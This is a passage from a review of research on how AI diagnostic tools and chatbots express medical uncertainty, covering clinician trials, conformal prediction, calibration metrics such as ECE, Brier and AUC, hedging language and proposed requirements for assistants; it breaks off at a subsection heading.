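The Barrett's system didn't show a number either, but its heatmap was steady in some cases and flickered in others. It was steady in 82.2% of the cases in which doctors corrected a mistake, and in 37.5% of those in which they abandoned a right answer. The doctors may have read flickering as a sign that the system was uncertain, but steady heatmaps may also have appeared on lesions that were easier to recognise. Roser and colleagues say a larger sample would be needed to find out.

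The doctors' confidence was not much help in spotting errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a mistake and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The second rise was not statistically significant, but it was at least as large and was based on only 31 cases. When the researchers took the AI away, confidence fell but accuracy didn't. In interviews, doctors who had rejected the AI's advice often could not say why, except that it "did not feel right".

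Better displays can help only if the AI expresses uncertainty about the right things. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a puzzle experiment with 210 people. Precise descriptions with well-targeted hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good.

### Strep throat by video

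A doctor on a video call can't swab a patient's throat, so it is hard to tell strep, which may need antibiotics, from a viral infection. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help 121 telehealth clinicians (*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*). For each of eight written cases with a photograph of the throat, each clinician predicted whether the patient had strep and chose supportive care, antibiotics or a test.

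The first four cases came with the Modified Centor Score, a familiar rule that estimates the chance of strep from age and symptoms. The other four came with a yes-or-no prediction from a mock-up AI. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three explanations of the AI's predictions:

- its overall error rates, next to those of a rapid strep test
- bars showing how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry tongue" had contributed
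- photographs of similar cases and of cases with the opposite result

Clinicians predicted strep more accurately with the AI than with the Centor Score, and agreed with the AI more often, but trusted it less. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reports average trust of 4.95 for the Centor Score, 4.65 for the AI with error rates and 4.62 for the AI with bars. The example photographs had no effect on trust. In cases without strep, clinicians asked for a confirmatory test 30% of the time with the Centor Score, 45% with the AI and error rates, and 51% with the AI and bars.

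Part of the difference in agreement comes from how the researchers measured it. The Centor Score gave patients with strep an 11–17% chance of having it and patients without strep a 5–10% chance. Gomez and colleagues counted clinicians as agreeing with the higher range if they predicted strep, but a clinician who sees a 15% chance and answers "no strep" has understood the score correctly. The AI gave only "positive" or "negative", which is much easier to agree with.

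The AI was also right every time, because the researchers had written its answers. The extra tests were therefore unnecessary, but the clinicians couldn't have known that. Asking for a swab seems reasonable when the alternative is to rely on an unfamiliar tool after four cases. Agreement and trust could diverge because a clinician can think the AI's answer is the best guess and still want to check it.

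The comparison between the AI and the Centor Score wasn't randomized. The score always came first, and the AI cases involved different patients, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain. The AI also made no mistakes, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would have caught them.

### Lists of diagnoses with a guarantee

An AI can give a list of diagnoses that is very likely to include the right one, instead of a single diagnosis and a score. Conformal prediction determines how long the list needs to be. Suppose a hospital wants lists that include the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients with headaches, and has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model didn't see in training.

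1. For each past case, the hospital notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and calculates 1 − *p*. A high result means that the true diagnosis surprised the model.
2. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold, *q*. (With *n* past cases and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.)
3. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis for which 1 − *p* is no greater than *q*.

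If *q* is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for migraine, 30% for tension headache, 11% for sinusitis and 4% for a bleed, it would contain migraine and tension headache. The guarantee is

P(true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 90%

and it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients resemble the past ones.

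However, the guarantee is an average over all patients, so if bleeds are rare, the lists could miss every one and still cover 90% of patients. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, but it would need enough past cases of bleeding, and the lists would probably get longer.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists of possible classes from three versions of conformal prediction with the judgements of several experts who had classified the same images of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who gets five possibilities for every patient learns little about which cases are difficult.

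Researchers have also adapted the method to software that outlines structures in medical images. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes maps that show where an outline is doubtful, mostly along edges and in areas the software has marked by mistake. The maps are meant to give clinicians specific areas to check so that they don't passively accept the outline. But they have not yet been shown to be useful in clinical practice, and the method can't be applied directly to commercial products because it needs the model's internal probabilities.

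These two studies evaluated the lists and maps, not the decisions clinicians make with them. Those decisions may not improve, since a calibrated score reduced use of the AI in the polyp study.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A hospital can also use the AI's confidence to decide who makes the diagnosis. The AI handles the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a doctor. With conformal prediction, for example, it could refer every patient whose list contains more than one diagnosis.

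*Computer-aided diagnosis system for predicting deeply invasive colorectal cancer* gives figures that show what this might achieve. The AI was highly confident about 193 of 303 bowel lesions and correct on 95.3% of those, compared with 78.2% of the other 110. Endoscopists using magnified images were correct on 94.1% of all the lesions. If they took over the 110 doubtful lesions and were equally accurate on them, overall accuracy would be about 95%, hardly better than the endoscopists alone. It would be lower if the doubtful lesions are harder for them too. The main benefit would be that experts had to assess only about a third of the lesions.

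Accuracy is a misleading measure here, though. The published percentages imply that only about 31 of the 303 lesions were deeply invasive cancers, and the AI found 61.3% of them. Classifying every lesion as not deeply invasive would have been right 90% of the time, slightly better than the AI's 89.1%. Before relying on such a system, a hospital would have to know how many of the missed cancers were in cases where the AI was confident, because no doctor would look at those again.

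Ba Srada and colleagues describe a study of 461 virtual urgent care visits in which reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the physicians' final ones (77.1% versus 67.1%). The study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence, which makes the AI look better than it would on all patients. The comparison is still fair for a service that refers those cases to doctors. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

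Another rule is to refer cases when the doctor and the AI disagree. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *A9 IMPLEMENTATION STRATEGIES TO OPTIMIZE DIAGNOSTIC ACCURACY OF COMPUTER-ASSISTED OPTICAL POLYP DIAGNOSIS*, set out to test this for polyps of up to 5 mm. Under their rule, the endoscopist's visual diagnosis replaces the laboratory examination only if it matches the AI's.

This rule is only as safe as agreement is informative. In the study where endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the AI 71.6%, accuracy was 78.1% when they agreed. If their errors had been independent, it would have been about 88%:

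(0.752 × 0.716) ÷ (0.752 × 0.716 + 0.248 × 0.284) ≈ 0.88

The gap probably arose because the endoscopists and the AI misjudged the same polyps. Agreement raised accuracy by only about three points, so an endoscopist would have been wrong to feel much surer because the AI agreed.

### When a language model agrees with the doctor

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with 17 GP trainees in Germany, conducted between March and June 2026, in which trainees described this kind of false reassurance. Nine used a language model to check a view they had already formed. One said that a hospital doctor can ring a senior colleague, but a GP working alone is more inclined to ask an AI.

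Eleven trainees said that AI made them less uncertain, and one said that the model's agreement made them feel "more vindicated". Nine trainees, including five of those eleven, described a false sense of security. One of the nine said that the AI's agreement removed some of the uncertainty, but "with such an aftertaste". Trainees also noticed that models answered with great certainty and admitted mistakes only when challenged.

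Twelve trainees had seen a model invent facts or contradict itself. Twelve said they checked its answers against guidelines or other standard sources, and six questioned the model itself, which is not an independent check. When a case was really uncertain, six still preferred to discuss it with colleagues or trainers.

These interviews show that some doctors notice the problem, but they do not show how common it is or whether it leads to wrong diagnoses. The researchers contacted 48 trainees, and those most interested in AI may have been the most likely to take part. Doctors who notice false reassurance may still be swayed by it, since three of the 17 acknowledged a case in which a model's answer could have strongly influenced them.

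Trainees could avoid suggestive questions by describing the symptoms without saying what they suspect. If the model then produces the same diagnosis, the match is more informative. The interviews didn't test this, but an experiment could easily compare questions that reveal the doctor's view with questions that don't.

### Explaining AI to a patient before surgery

Clinicians sometimes have to explain information from an AI to patients. A randomized trial at a hospital in Ağrı, Türkiye, comes close to testing this. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) assigned 120 adults awaiting planned surgery to one of two short conversations with a nurse.

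In one group, the nurse spent five to seven minutes explaining that AI may support health professionals but doesn't replace them, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. The nurse added that information from AI may be general or uncertain and that professionals have to interpret it for each patient. In the other group, the nurse spent about as long discussing ordinary preparation for surgery and did not mention AI. Each of the six nurses spoke to ten patients in each group. AI played no part in the patients' care, so the nurses had no AI advice to explain.

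| Outcome | AI explanation | Ordinary conversation | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about AI (4 to 20) | 7.33 | 11.70 | −2.51 |
| Clarity of information (4 to 20) | 17.20 | 12.80 | 2.30 |
| Trust in the clinical team (4 to 20) | 16.20 | 12.43 | 1.95 |
| Anxiety before surgery (4 to 20) | 9.28 | 12.48 | −1.15 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −2.51 means that about 96% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who heard the AI explanation would report less uncertainty than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. That is a very large effect for a conversation of a few minutes.

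The result is plausible, however, as a measure of whether patients had taken in what the nurse said. The researchers wrote the questions, which closely matched the nurse's script, so the patients who heard it had an advantage over the group that didn't. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen make the same point and warn against treating the result as a clinical effect. They add that patients may have felt more certain without understanding AI any better, because the questions measured how uncertain they felt, not whether their beliefs were correct.

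The fall in anxiety is harder to explain. The questionnaire measures worry about the anaesthetic and the operation, neither of which involved AI. Yet anxiety fell by at least one point in all 60 patients who heard about AI, compared with eight of the 60 in the other group. After adjustment for starting anxiety, the difference between the groups was 2.56 points, which the researchers acknowledge is larger than preparation for surgery usually achieves.

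Patients knew which conversation they had received, so they may have reported less anxiety to please the nurse or because they felt they ought to be calmer. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen argue against this explanation because adjusting for patients' expectations changed the result by only 0.01 points. But they measured those expectations before the conversation, so the adjustment can't account for expectations the conversation created. They also looked for signs that clearer information or greater trust had reduced anxiety, and found no convincing evidence of either.

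The changes in anxiety were also surprisingly uniform. The confidence interval for the average fall among patients who heard the AI explanation (2.10 to 2.57 points) implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.9. But at the start, answers to the four anxiety questions had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.54). Taken at face value, that implies random error of about 1.7 points in a single score, so individual changes should have varied much more. Alpha can understate reliability, and patients may have remembered their earlier answers because they completed all the questionnaires on the same day. Even so, the pattern is odd enough to justify examining the individual answers, which the researchers offer to share on request.

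Gökmen and Demir Gökmen conclude that the explanation probably reduced anxiety, but by less than the trial suggests. Even that may overstate the effect, because the trial was unblinded and took place at one hospital, and there is no clear reason why hearing about AI should calm someone about an anaesthetic. A more useful trial would give patients a real AI prediction about their own operation, vary how the clinician explains its uncertainty, and check whether the patients understood it.

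## Tests of whether models' stated confidence matches their errors

The German GP trainees noticed that language models sounded certain even when they were wrong. To test that impression, researchers need to know how confident a model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. On exam questions, they can check answers against the key, but confidence is harder to measure because the several ways of extracting it often give different results.

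### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of each option's number. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, did this with the Spanish exam that ranks doctors for specialist training. They rescaled the four probabilities (*q*) to add up to 1:

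confidence in option *k* = *q*ₖ ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄)

Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence when answers are longer. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Taking the tenth root corrects for length and gives 90% again, but this is still the probability of the wording, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true.

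The simplest alternative is to ask the model how certain it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) showed models their own answers and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and users can do it too, but the rating is only more text from the same model.

Researchers can also measure how much a model's answers vary by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, as with the ten answers about the teacher's migraine. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, without writing text. Across three runs, the models repeated the same answer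 on 92–100% of questions but were right on only 68–89%, so some of the answers they repeated were wrong.

A model's token probabilities can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the two on 2,522 American exam questions in May and June 2024. They used the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. For GPT-4o it was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence, which is normally the only one of the two that chatbot users can get. The nine models tested, all now superseded, mostly stated confidence levels that were multiples of five above 80, whether or not their answers were right.

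### Scoring ten answers

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the usual measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

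The Brier score works on individual answers. If *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for *N* answers

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
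| 60% | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

The ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) ÷ 10 = 0.225.

Now suppose the model gives the same ten answers but attaches 60% confidence to each. Six of the ten are right, so the ECE falls to 0, the best possible score. But the AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.5, because the model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation, and it gets slightly worse, rising to 0.24.

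A model can also be badly overconfident about its mistakes and still have a perfect AUC of 1, for example if it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. A hospital with enough past cases could correct for this by treating anything below 97% as doubtful, but no threshold can fix a model that is equally confident about everything.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, in either direction. A model that states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 without making any confident errors. An underconfident model that states 80% and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE. Boie and colleagues therefore misread the measure when they write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is "confidently wrong".

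### The newest measurements

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Jev 1.13, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, on September 26 and 27, 2026. GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for each option, while Jev returns its probabilities automatically. The questions came from three datasets. MetaMedQA consists of exam questions, some of which have no correct medical option. PubMedQA has questions about what the evidence in a research abstract supports, and DiagnosisArena contains difficult published cases.

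| Questions | Model | Right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| PubMedQA (500) | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 |
| DiagnosisArena (915) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 |

(GPT-6 Sol used its default, medium level of reasoning.)

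The DiagnosisArena results show the same problem as the ten-answer example. The two models' calibration errors did not differ significantly, but Jev's stated confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Jev gave a probability of at least 90% to only 17% of its answers, and almost a quarter of those were wrong. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% to 71% of its answers and was right on 91% of them. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Sol was right on about 61% of the rest, so its stated confidence would be useful for choosing which cases a doctor should check.

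GPT-6 Sol did worse on MetaMedQA, where it gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. The published percentages imply that 148 of the 237 errors were on the 162 questions for which the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". On questions with a correct medical option, it was right 94.6% of the time. Its high calibration error therefore seems to come largely from failing to identify questions that have no answer.

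Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but this didn't make it more useful for deciding which answers to accept. Among the roughly half of answers each model gave with the most confidence, both were right about 94% of the time, because GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall. A hospital that can set its own confidence threshold might therefore prefer GPT-6 Sol despite its worse calibration. Someone at home who reads "95% sure" needs that number to be accurate because they can't adjust a threshold.

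Freyer and colleagues ran their 13 decision models on 1,273 American exam questions between October 6 and 12, 2026. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best model to 12.8% for the worst. A reader who learned to trust "90%" from one model could therefore trust another model too much.

#### Smaller models that a hospital can run itself

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. Doctors sat the most recent exam in January 2026, after all four models had been released, so the models could not have memorised its questions. On that exam, the models' average confidence was 92–99%, but they answered only 66–79% of questions correctly. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.16 to 0.26, and their AUC from 0.81 to 0.87.

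MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, so comparing the two shows what that training changed. Across eight exams, MedGemma was 4.7 percentage points less confident than Gemma and 2.3 points less accurate. Its ECE was 0.026 lower, but its AUC was practically the same, so the training lowered its confidence overall without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

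In 13–38% of their correct answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a medically unsound reason, but they were no less confident in these answers than in the others. The true share is probably lower, because another language model judged the reasons and sometimes marked a sound one as wrong.

The Spanish exam awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises a candidate's score on average whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Each model was right 30–45% of the time even on the tenth of answers it was least sure of, so leaving questions blank would not have helped. Wrong answers in medicine often carry steeper penalties. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, a model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

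Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. They argue that this encourages developers to train overconfident models. None of the technical reports they examined for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave a calibration result.

### Results for older models

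Newer models have replaced those in the following studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In a study published in June 2026, Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 medical questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, at 0.060. It was followed by GPT-5 (0.063), GPT-5-mini (0.091), GPT-5-nano (0.092), Gemini 2.5 (0.094) and GPT-4o (0.127). These figures can't show whether GPT-6 Sol is worse calibrated than GPT-5, because MetaMedQA deliberately includes questions with no answer.

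Calibration also varied by subject. Across the six models, average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A single score for all of medicine can therefore hide subjects in which a model's confidence is much less reliable. However, the researchers did not control for question difficulty.

Studies with images show that calibration results depend heavily on the measure used. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested diagnosis of blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had similar Brier scores (0.104 and 0.109), but Claude's ECE was three times as high (0.251 compared with 0.083). Claude's higher ECE may reflect underconfidence, since a model with such a low Brier score is unlikely to have been badly overconfident.

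*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared models' stated confidence with their agreement across 20 repeated answers. Gemini-3-Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.208 using its first stated confidence and 0.168 using the share of repeats that gave the most common answer. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the figures were 0.340 and 0.304. Using agreement seemed to reduce the error a little, but the differences could be due to chance.

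### Whether hedges carry information

Most chatbot users see words such as "probably" rather than percentages. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether nine models could choose suitable words for a prediction. Each model saw 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a patient's chance of having cancer. It then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. In the 2011 taxonomy's terms, the first choice describes probability and the second ambiguity.

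The researchers scored models from 0 to 1 on whether they used stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its words closely matched published expert definitions. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no other model did better. The models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

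The test may have been a little harsh. For a risk of about 55%, the most uncertain predictions in the experiment would range from roughly 41% to 68%, and the most certain from 52% to 58%. Neither range warrants the phrase "completely uncertain", but models lost points for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score.

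A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, as a doctor might always say "possible" to mean "likely". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions that were not specifically medical. It measured a model's confidence in each sentence by generating further answers and counting how many contradicted it. If, on average, 80% of the further answers were consistent with a model's "probably" sentences, then "probably" meant 80% for that model.

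The level of confidence behind a hedge changed from one kind of question to another. For GPT-5, it differed from the hedge's usual value by an average of 11 percentage points within the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. Gemini-3.1-Pro varied less (8 and 12 points), but its hedges all stood for much the same level of confidence.

Models ranked their hedges fairly consistently, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the options. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions was 0.86 with that option and 0.39 without it. Whether a model hedges is therefore much more informative than which hedge it uses. But they did not define confidence by whether the answers were right, so even the presence of a hedge shows only how consistent the model is.

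### Doubt that a question could remove

OpenAI's HealthBench tries to take into account the reason for a doubt, which a confidence score doesn't capture. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check whether written answers to health questions meet each criterion from physicians. Physicians also sorted some of the questions into three groups: those with reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase; those with only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer; and those with no uncertainty.

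The teacher's doubts about her headache include the first two kinds. The assistant should ask when she had her scan, but it can only explain that nobody can be sure whether the headache will return. If she asks what a CT scan is, it should answer without hedging.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether an answer met a single criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Reducible uncertainty in the question, such as missing information, multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty made no difference. For example, if physicians disagreed about 20% of answers to clear questions, they would disagree about 39% of answers to questions with missing information.

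One possible explanation is that physicians accept "nobody knows" when it is true, but differ on whether an assistant should ask for more information before giving even a provisional answer. They disagreed most often on criteria about seeking context (30%) and least often on criteria about hedging (19%). GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, so a better grading model can't easily solve the problem. Small differences between assistants' scores on questions with missing information may be due more to the graders' preferences than to differences between the assistants.

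Another approach is to train a model to notice when the evidence is insufficient. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, published in npj Digital Medicine, describes one such system, ConfiDx. Its developers further trained open language models on diagnostic criteria and annotated patient notes, some of which had incomplete evidence for a diagnosis. Besides suggesting a diagnosis, ConfiDx has to recognise when a note doesn't support a definite one and explain why. It did this better than the models its developers compared it with.

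An explanation of what is missing is more useful to a doctor than "70% confident" because it can suggest the next test. But a clinical note contains what a professional thought worth recording. The teacher's one-sentence message leaves out much more, so a model that does well with notes may not know what to ask her.

### What chatbots do when nobody prompts them to doubt

Models still rarely indicate that a question can't be answered. GPT-6 Sol selected "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the MetaMedQA questions where that was the correct answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o did so for 3.7%, so several generations of models improved this only slightly. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt that some questions might be unanswerable raised its figure to between 44% and 52%. The company that runs an assistant could add such a warning, which most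 patients wouldn't think to do themselves.

The test may slightly exaggerate the problem, because 100 of the 162 questions concerned an organ that doesn't exist, and "None of the above" is a sensible reply to some of those. Jev chose it for 38 of them, but it chose a medical answer for 52, which is much harder to justify.

Older chatbots also gave patients little warning of serious errors. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models expressed high confidence in 88% of their worst answers. The share was 100% for Grok, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

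A warning on every answer has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever its wording, because it doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Counting disclaimers measures how often a company warns its users, but not whether users can tell which answers to doubt.

Chatbots may also explain probabilities less often when a condition is severe or the user sounds anxious, according to a finding cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues. The original study, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), more narrowly measured how often replies contained no numerical interpretation of words such as "rare" and "common". The researchers sent simulated patient questions about these words to four chatbots, all now superseded, between March 10 and 13, 2025.

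ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its replies, Gemini 2.0 in 93%, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Anxious wording from the user multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. When the user sounded anxious, Claude gave no number in 43% of its replies. Anxious users got longer replies that were slightly easier to read, possibly as reassurance. But most patients want numbers, and a frightened patient who thinks "rare" means one in ten might find the real figure more reassuring than extra text.

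When the researchers required a number, the chatbots' answers varied widely. For "common", Claude gave 16.5%, Grok 24.5%, ChatGPT 38.5% and Gemini 65.5%. In a European drug leaflet the word means 1% to 10%, so a patient who asked any of the four to explain the leaflet would have been given too high an estimate of the risk.

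## Requirements for what an assistant should say

Most of the evidence on communicating medical uncertainty is about doctors, so its value for AI assistants depends on how much of it also applies to them.

### What carries over from doctors

Patients need the same information from an assistant as from a clinician. The teacher with the headache has to decide whether to go back to hospital, so she needs to know what might be wrong, how likely it is and what to watch for. Findings about how people understand words and numbers probably apply best to assistants, because participants in most of those experiments read from a page or a screen with no doctor present. Someone who takes "rare" to mean one in ten will make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer. Findings about trust and satisfaction are riskier to apply, because viewers of the British videos were judging a person whose manner they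 could see and who could offer a lumbar puncture.

An assistant can't examine the patient as a doctor can, so it has to ask the patient for some of what an examination would have found, or send them to someone who can look. Patients can do a few checks themselves, such as the tumbler test for meningococcal disease, in which people press a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022), a review of 95 documents on safety-netting, found that a demonstration of the test made it clearer what to look for than spoken or written information alone.

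A doctor can also follow up. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* separates follow-up ("come back on Tuesday") from safety-netting advice, which depends on what happens ("come back if the redness spreads"). Unless the product sends reminders, an assistant won't notice that a patient has missed Tuesday's follow-up, so its first answer has to explain fully when the patient should seek help.

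Doctors can lose their reputation and their licence, and patients can complain about them to the General Medical Council. An assistant has no licence, so users have less reason to trust what it says and a greater need for evidence they can check.

Finally, a chatbot can't see a patient frown, so the closest human comparison may be a telephone consultation. Friedemann Smith and colleagues advise doctors on the phone to make up for this by asking careful questions and actively seeking feedback from the patient. They also suggest emailing a leaflet so that the patient doesn't have to remember everything. The assistant has an advantage here, because a chat leaves a written copy.

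An assistant can be tested far more thoroughly than a doctor. Researchers heard each of the 36 British hospital doctors explain the headache case once. They can give an assistant the same case thousands of times, changing one word each time, and count how often it is right when it writes "probably". That makes it fair to hold an assistant to a stricter standard. The stakes are also higher, because a doctor's misleading phrase reaches only that doctor's patients, while an assistant can repeat one to everyone who asks.

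### Eight requirements

The requirements in the table are inferences from this evidence, and no regulator has adopted them. They are graded "direct" if studies of AI support them, "inferred" if the support is evidence about doctors or printed information, and "reasoned" if the support is an argument. Some grades are split because evidence that models do something badly doesn't show that patients fare better when models do it well.

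| | The assistant should | An answer passes if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name what is uncertain and why | A reader can tell which fact is in doubt, and whether the cause is missing information, the limits of medicine or the assistant's own limits | Inferred |
| 2 | Ask for missing facts that could change the advice | It asks for each fact on a list that doctors drew up beforehand, and for little else | Direct, from users' ratings |
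| 3 | Rank the possibilities and name any dangerous one not ruled out | The likeliest cause comes first, and each dangerous condition on the doctors' list appears by name, with some idea of how likely it is | Inferred |
| 4 | Add a next step, a time limit and warning signs | It has at least one instruction of the form "if this happens, do that", and a deadline | Inferred |
| 5 | Give numbers with their reference group, and a range where the evidence allows | Each number matches its source and comes with the people it describes and any period it covers | Inferred |
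| 6 | Attach doubt to the claim concerned | Doubtful claims carry a hedge, and firm claims in the same answer don't | Direct, but mixed |
| 7 | Justify the answer with checkable grounds and say what would change it | A reader can find the grounds in a source or in their own message, and the answer names a finding that would change the advice | Partly direct, mostly reasoned |
| 8 | Express the same confidence on the same evidence | Rewording the question leaves the ranking, the urgency and the stated confidence unchanged | Direct that models fail; benefit reasoned |

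#### Naming the doubt

The GMC already expects doctors to explain whether they are personally unsure or the matter is inherently uncertain. Friedemann Smith and colleagues concluded that explaining the doubt and the reasons for the plan avoids false reassurance and makes patients more confident about coming back. Only two of the 64 research articles in their review were randomised trials, so their conclusion is more a theory of how safety-netting works than a measured effect. An assistant can leave out doubts that don't affect what the user should do, such as which virus is causing an ordinary cold.

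A language model may not be able to give the real reason for its doubt. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took difficult published cases, removed the correct diagnosis from the options and gave models a way to reject the rest. GPT-5.2, since superseded, rejected the remaining diagnoses about half the time when that option read "None of the above", but only a quarter of the time when it read "I don't know" and a fifth of the time when it read "I need assistance". All three had the same practical effect, so whether the model admitted doubt depended heavily on how the option was worded.

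That is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its own thinking, but an assistant can give most reasons for doubt without such an account. For example, anyone can check whether the teacher's message gave the time of her scan. Only a statement such as "I'm often wrong about this kind of question" needs outside evidence, which the developer can supply by measuring the error rate.

#### Asking for what is missing

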